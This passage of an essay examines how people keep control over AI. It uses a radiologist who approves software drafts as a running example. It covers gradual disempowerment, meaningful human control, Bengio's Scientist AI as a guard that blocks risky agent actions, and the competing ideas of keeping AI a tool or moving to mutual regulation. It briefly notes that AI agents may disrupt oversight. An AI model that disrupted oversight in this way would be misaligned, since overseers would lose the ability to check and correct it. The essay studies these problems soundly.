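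Another objection is that people whose AI systems obey them could use those systems to notice what was happening and prevent it. Governments can still tax AI companies, and citizens can still vote for governments that will. Kulveit and colleagues reply that competition would put any one country or company that held back at a disadvantage. This may be right, but it makes timing very important, because people have the most power to set rules while institutions still depend on people. States that depend on oil revenue are a partial precedent. Some are barely accountable to their citizens, but Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

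The argument is also hard to test. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people may not notice the decline until they have already given up authority, and says that gradual disempowerment still needs a clear formal definition. Kulveit and colleagues want research on how to tell helpful AI from AI that displaces human influence, and on where the thresholds lie. A hospital could make a modest start by recording how often doctors' objections lead to a change in the software and checking whether that number falls over the years.

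I think the argument describes a real mechanism and gives people a reason to act early. It doesn't show that the outcome is likely, because each step depends on how much AI improves and what people do in the meantime.

### How a person can sign a decision without making it

Late in the afternoon, a doctor reviews a software-drafted report that identifies a shadow on a patient's lung as an old scar. The software has already classified the scan as non-urgent and selected an earlier scan for comparison. It lets her choose between discharging the patient and repeating the X-ray in a year. She has forty seconds to review the case, and she glances at the image and clicks "approve".

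观潮 argues that when a person signs off on a decision but software chose the question, the evidence and the options, the real decision happened earlier in the chain. It also argues that the ability to say no is the first thing people lose, and the loss they notice least.

But an experienced doctor may need only a few seconds to see that the shadow is a scar, and she has then made the decision even though software prepared it. A better test is whether she would have stopped a draft that called a tumour a scar. If she would have signed that one too, her signature made no difference to the patient. A hospital can find out by planting errors, as Margondai and colleagues recommend.

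Requiring more people to sign off may not help. In May 2026 Starbucks Korea launched a "Tank Day" promotion for a tumbler on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, with a slogan that many people took as mocking the country's democracy movement. The company's internal investigation reportedly found that an AI tool had written the slogan. Chin and colleagues recount that seven people took part in a four-stage approval process. Some signed without opening the attachments, and none raised the historical problem. The slogan was reportedly added later and never submitted for approval, so careful reviewers might have missed it too, but the date and the word "tank" should have worried anyone paying attention.

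In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven propose two conditions for people to have meaningful control in such cases. Tracking requires the whole system, including its people, to respond to the relevant moral reasons of those who design and use it, and to the relevant facts. Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

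A patient's severe breathlessness is a good reason to examine her scan first. If the software reads only images and nobody can move her up the queue, the system fails the tracking condition. It fails the tracing condition if the doctor doesn't know what the software tends to miss, its maker doesn't know how the hospital uses it, and the manager who bought it knows neither. A system can also meet one condition without the other. If a manager knows that the software doesn't account for breathlessness and installs it anyway, the manager is clearly responsible, but the system still doesn't respond to the patient's need.

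Neither condition requires the doctor to check every draft. People may have meaningful control even when no doctor reads the scan, provided the head of radiology has tested the software, knows its weaknesses and limits it to cases it handles well. If a doctor signs a draft in a hurry, people may still have no meaningful control over the result. The conditions are harder to apply when people's reasons conflict, because the tracking condition doesn't specify whose reasons should prevail. For example, the patient may want a thorough reading while the hospital wants a fast one.

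Responsibility can also end up with the wrong person. If a doctor is legally responsible for every draft she signs, but her employer gives her forty seconds to review each one, she bears the blame for a process she doesn't control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

### Keeping AI a tool

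Many people respond to these dangers with a simple proposal:

1. People can control tools.
2. People can build AI that remains a tool.
3. So people will keep control if they build only AI of that kind.

The first premise is open to doubt. Margaryan, who argues that AI is a tool, also warns that people may come to depend on such tools and the logic built into them. The hospital's queue software has no intentions and acts only on the queue, yet it already limits what the doctor can see and decide.

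The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technology, defends the second premise in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He thinks the main danger comes from combining high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. AI with only one or two of these properties can still be very useful, and he wants people to build that without combining all three. He proposes legal limits on the computing power used to train and run AI, strict liability for developers who combine all three properties, and safety requirements that increase with the risk. A program that reads X-rays very well and does nothing else would be acceptable. A system that could diagnose any illness, plan the treatment, argue with insurers and carry it all out unsupervised would come close to what he wants to prevent.

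In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, a founder of modern AI research, and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" with no goals of its own. One part would propose theories to explain the data, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities. It might tell the doctor that a shadow is 70 per cent likely to be a scar, 20 per cent an infection and 10 per cent a tumour, and leave her to decide what to do. Bengio and his colleagues would also use it as a guard on AI agents. It would estimate how likely an agent's next action was to cause harm, and block the action if the risk was too high. People would still have to choose how much risk was acceptable.

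The writer Gwern Branwen had already argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that such restraint would be hard to maintain, because the people who build and buy AI face two pressures to make it more autonomous. The first is economic, since a tool that waits for approval is only as fast as the person who approves. If a scan arrives at two in the morning, an agent can order the follow-up immediately, while a tool waits for the doctor. The second is that autonomy makes a system more capable. A system that can choose which data to look at, which calculations to run and which experiments to try will learn more than one limited to what people give it. So even someone who only wants a better tool has a reason to make it more like an agent.

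The spread of AI agents since then suggests that Branwen was right about the pressures. But he shows what people have an incentive to do, and laws can change incentives. A drug company could make money sooner by selling untested medicines, but regulators mostly prevent this. Aguirre's limits and liability rules are meant to work the same way. It is unclear whether enough countries would adopt them, since a country that stayed out might gain a large advantage.

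Chin and colleagues suggest precautions that don't need an international agreement. An organisation can use AI mainly for low-level goals, where people soon find out whether the result was good, and use it only for advice on strategy, where mistakes may take years to appear. It can also give AI more responsibility in small, reversible steps, and go back a step when the AI does worse than the arrangement it replaced. To be able to go back, a hospital would have to keep enough radiologists to do the work.

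Keeping AI a tool would protect the hospital from an agent that pursued its own plans, but it would do little about a doctor who approves drafts without reading them. If a Scientist AI were nearly always right, she might check its answers even less. So the argument also has to assume that people will keep the time and skill to disagree with their tools, which doesn't follow from the design of the AI.

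### Replacing control with mutual regulation

The last argument is the one Gutoreva and colleagues make:

1. AI influences the judgment that people use to oversee it.
2. So people cannot oversee it independently, from outside.
3. So control should give way to mutual regulation, in which people and AI limit one another.

The first premise is plausible, but the second holds only for people whose judgment the AI has influenced. A second radiologist who hasn't seen the software's draft can read the same scan, and the hospital can compare a year of drafts with what surgeons and laboratories later found. The software's effect on the first doctor doesn't influence either check.

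Gutoreva and colleagues worry that AI agents disrupt oversight. That is a good reason to have someone else do the checking and to limit what an agent may do in the meantime, both of which are still forms of control from outside.

Some forms of mutual regulation would be useful. The doctor could reject the software's drafts and restrict the cases it handles, and the software could prompt her to look again after she had approved fifty drafts in a row. Gutoreva and colleagues point to systems that estimate a person's mental state and time their support to suit it. A hospital could use one to slow the queue when a doctor is getting tired.

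However, somebody has to decide how tired is too tired. A manager could use the same estimates to send more work to any doctor who still seemed alert. Gutoreva and colleagues say that people should keep responsibility for setting goals and making value judgments. If they do, the two sides aren't equal, and the arrangement is a form of human control with better feedback from the machine. If the software could impose limits that nobody at the hospital could override, the regulation would be more mutual, but the hospital would have given some control to the company that configured the software.

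The limits also need adjusting, because making the parts of a system fit together usually reduces what each can do. Chin and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between alignment and variety. If the software holds the doctor to standard guidelines, she will make fewer careless mistakes but won't be able to help a patient whose case is unusual. If she can dismiss every warning with a click, the warnings will prevent few mistakes. Someone above both of them has to watch the results and change the balance, so mutual regulation still requires control at a higher level.

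It is also unclear how to measure success. Agreement between doctor and software is as poor a measure of it as it was of integration. Gutoreva and colleagues cite a more promising approach, which separates how often people rely on AI from how well they choose when to rely on it. Suppose the software makes mistakes in 10 of 100 drafts, and two doctors each overrule it 10 times. The first overrules exactly the 10 wrong drafts and leaves no errors. The second overrules at random. On average she corrects one mistake, leaves nine, and spoils nine drafts that were right, so she ends up with 18 errors, compared with 10 for the software alone. Both doctors relied on the software equally often, so their rate of reliance doesn't show that only the first was regulating it.

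To use this measure, the hospital needs to know which drafts were wrong, and it can learn that only from evidence outside the pair, such as later scans and biopsies. It would also need to test whether its doctors can still read scans unaided, and whether they can refuse a draft without their managers penalising them for being slow. Gutoreva and colleagues admit that finding ways to measure their main ideas is still an open problem. Until someone solves it, a hospital could try the prompts and the fatigue warnings, but it would be reckless to give up its audits, second readers or right to cancel the contract in exchange.
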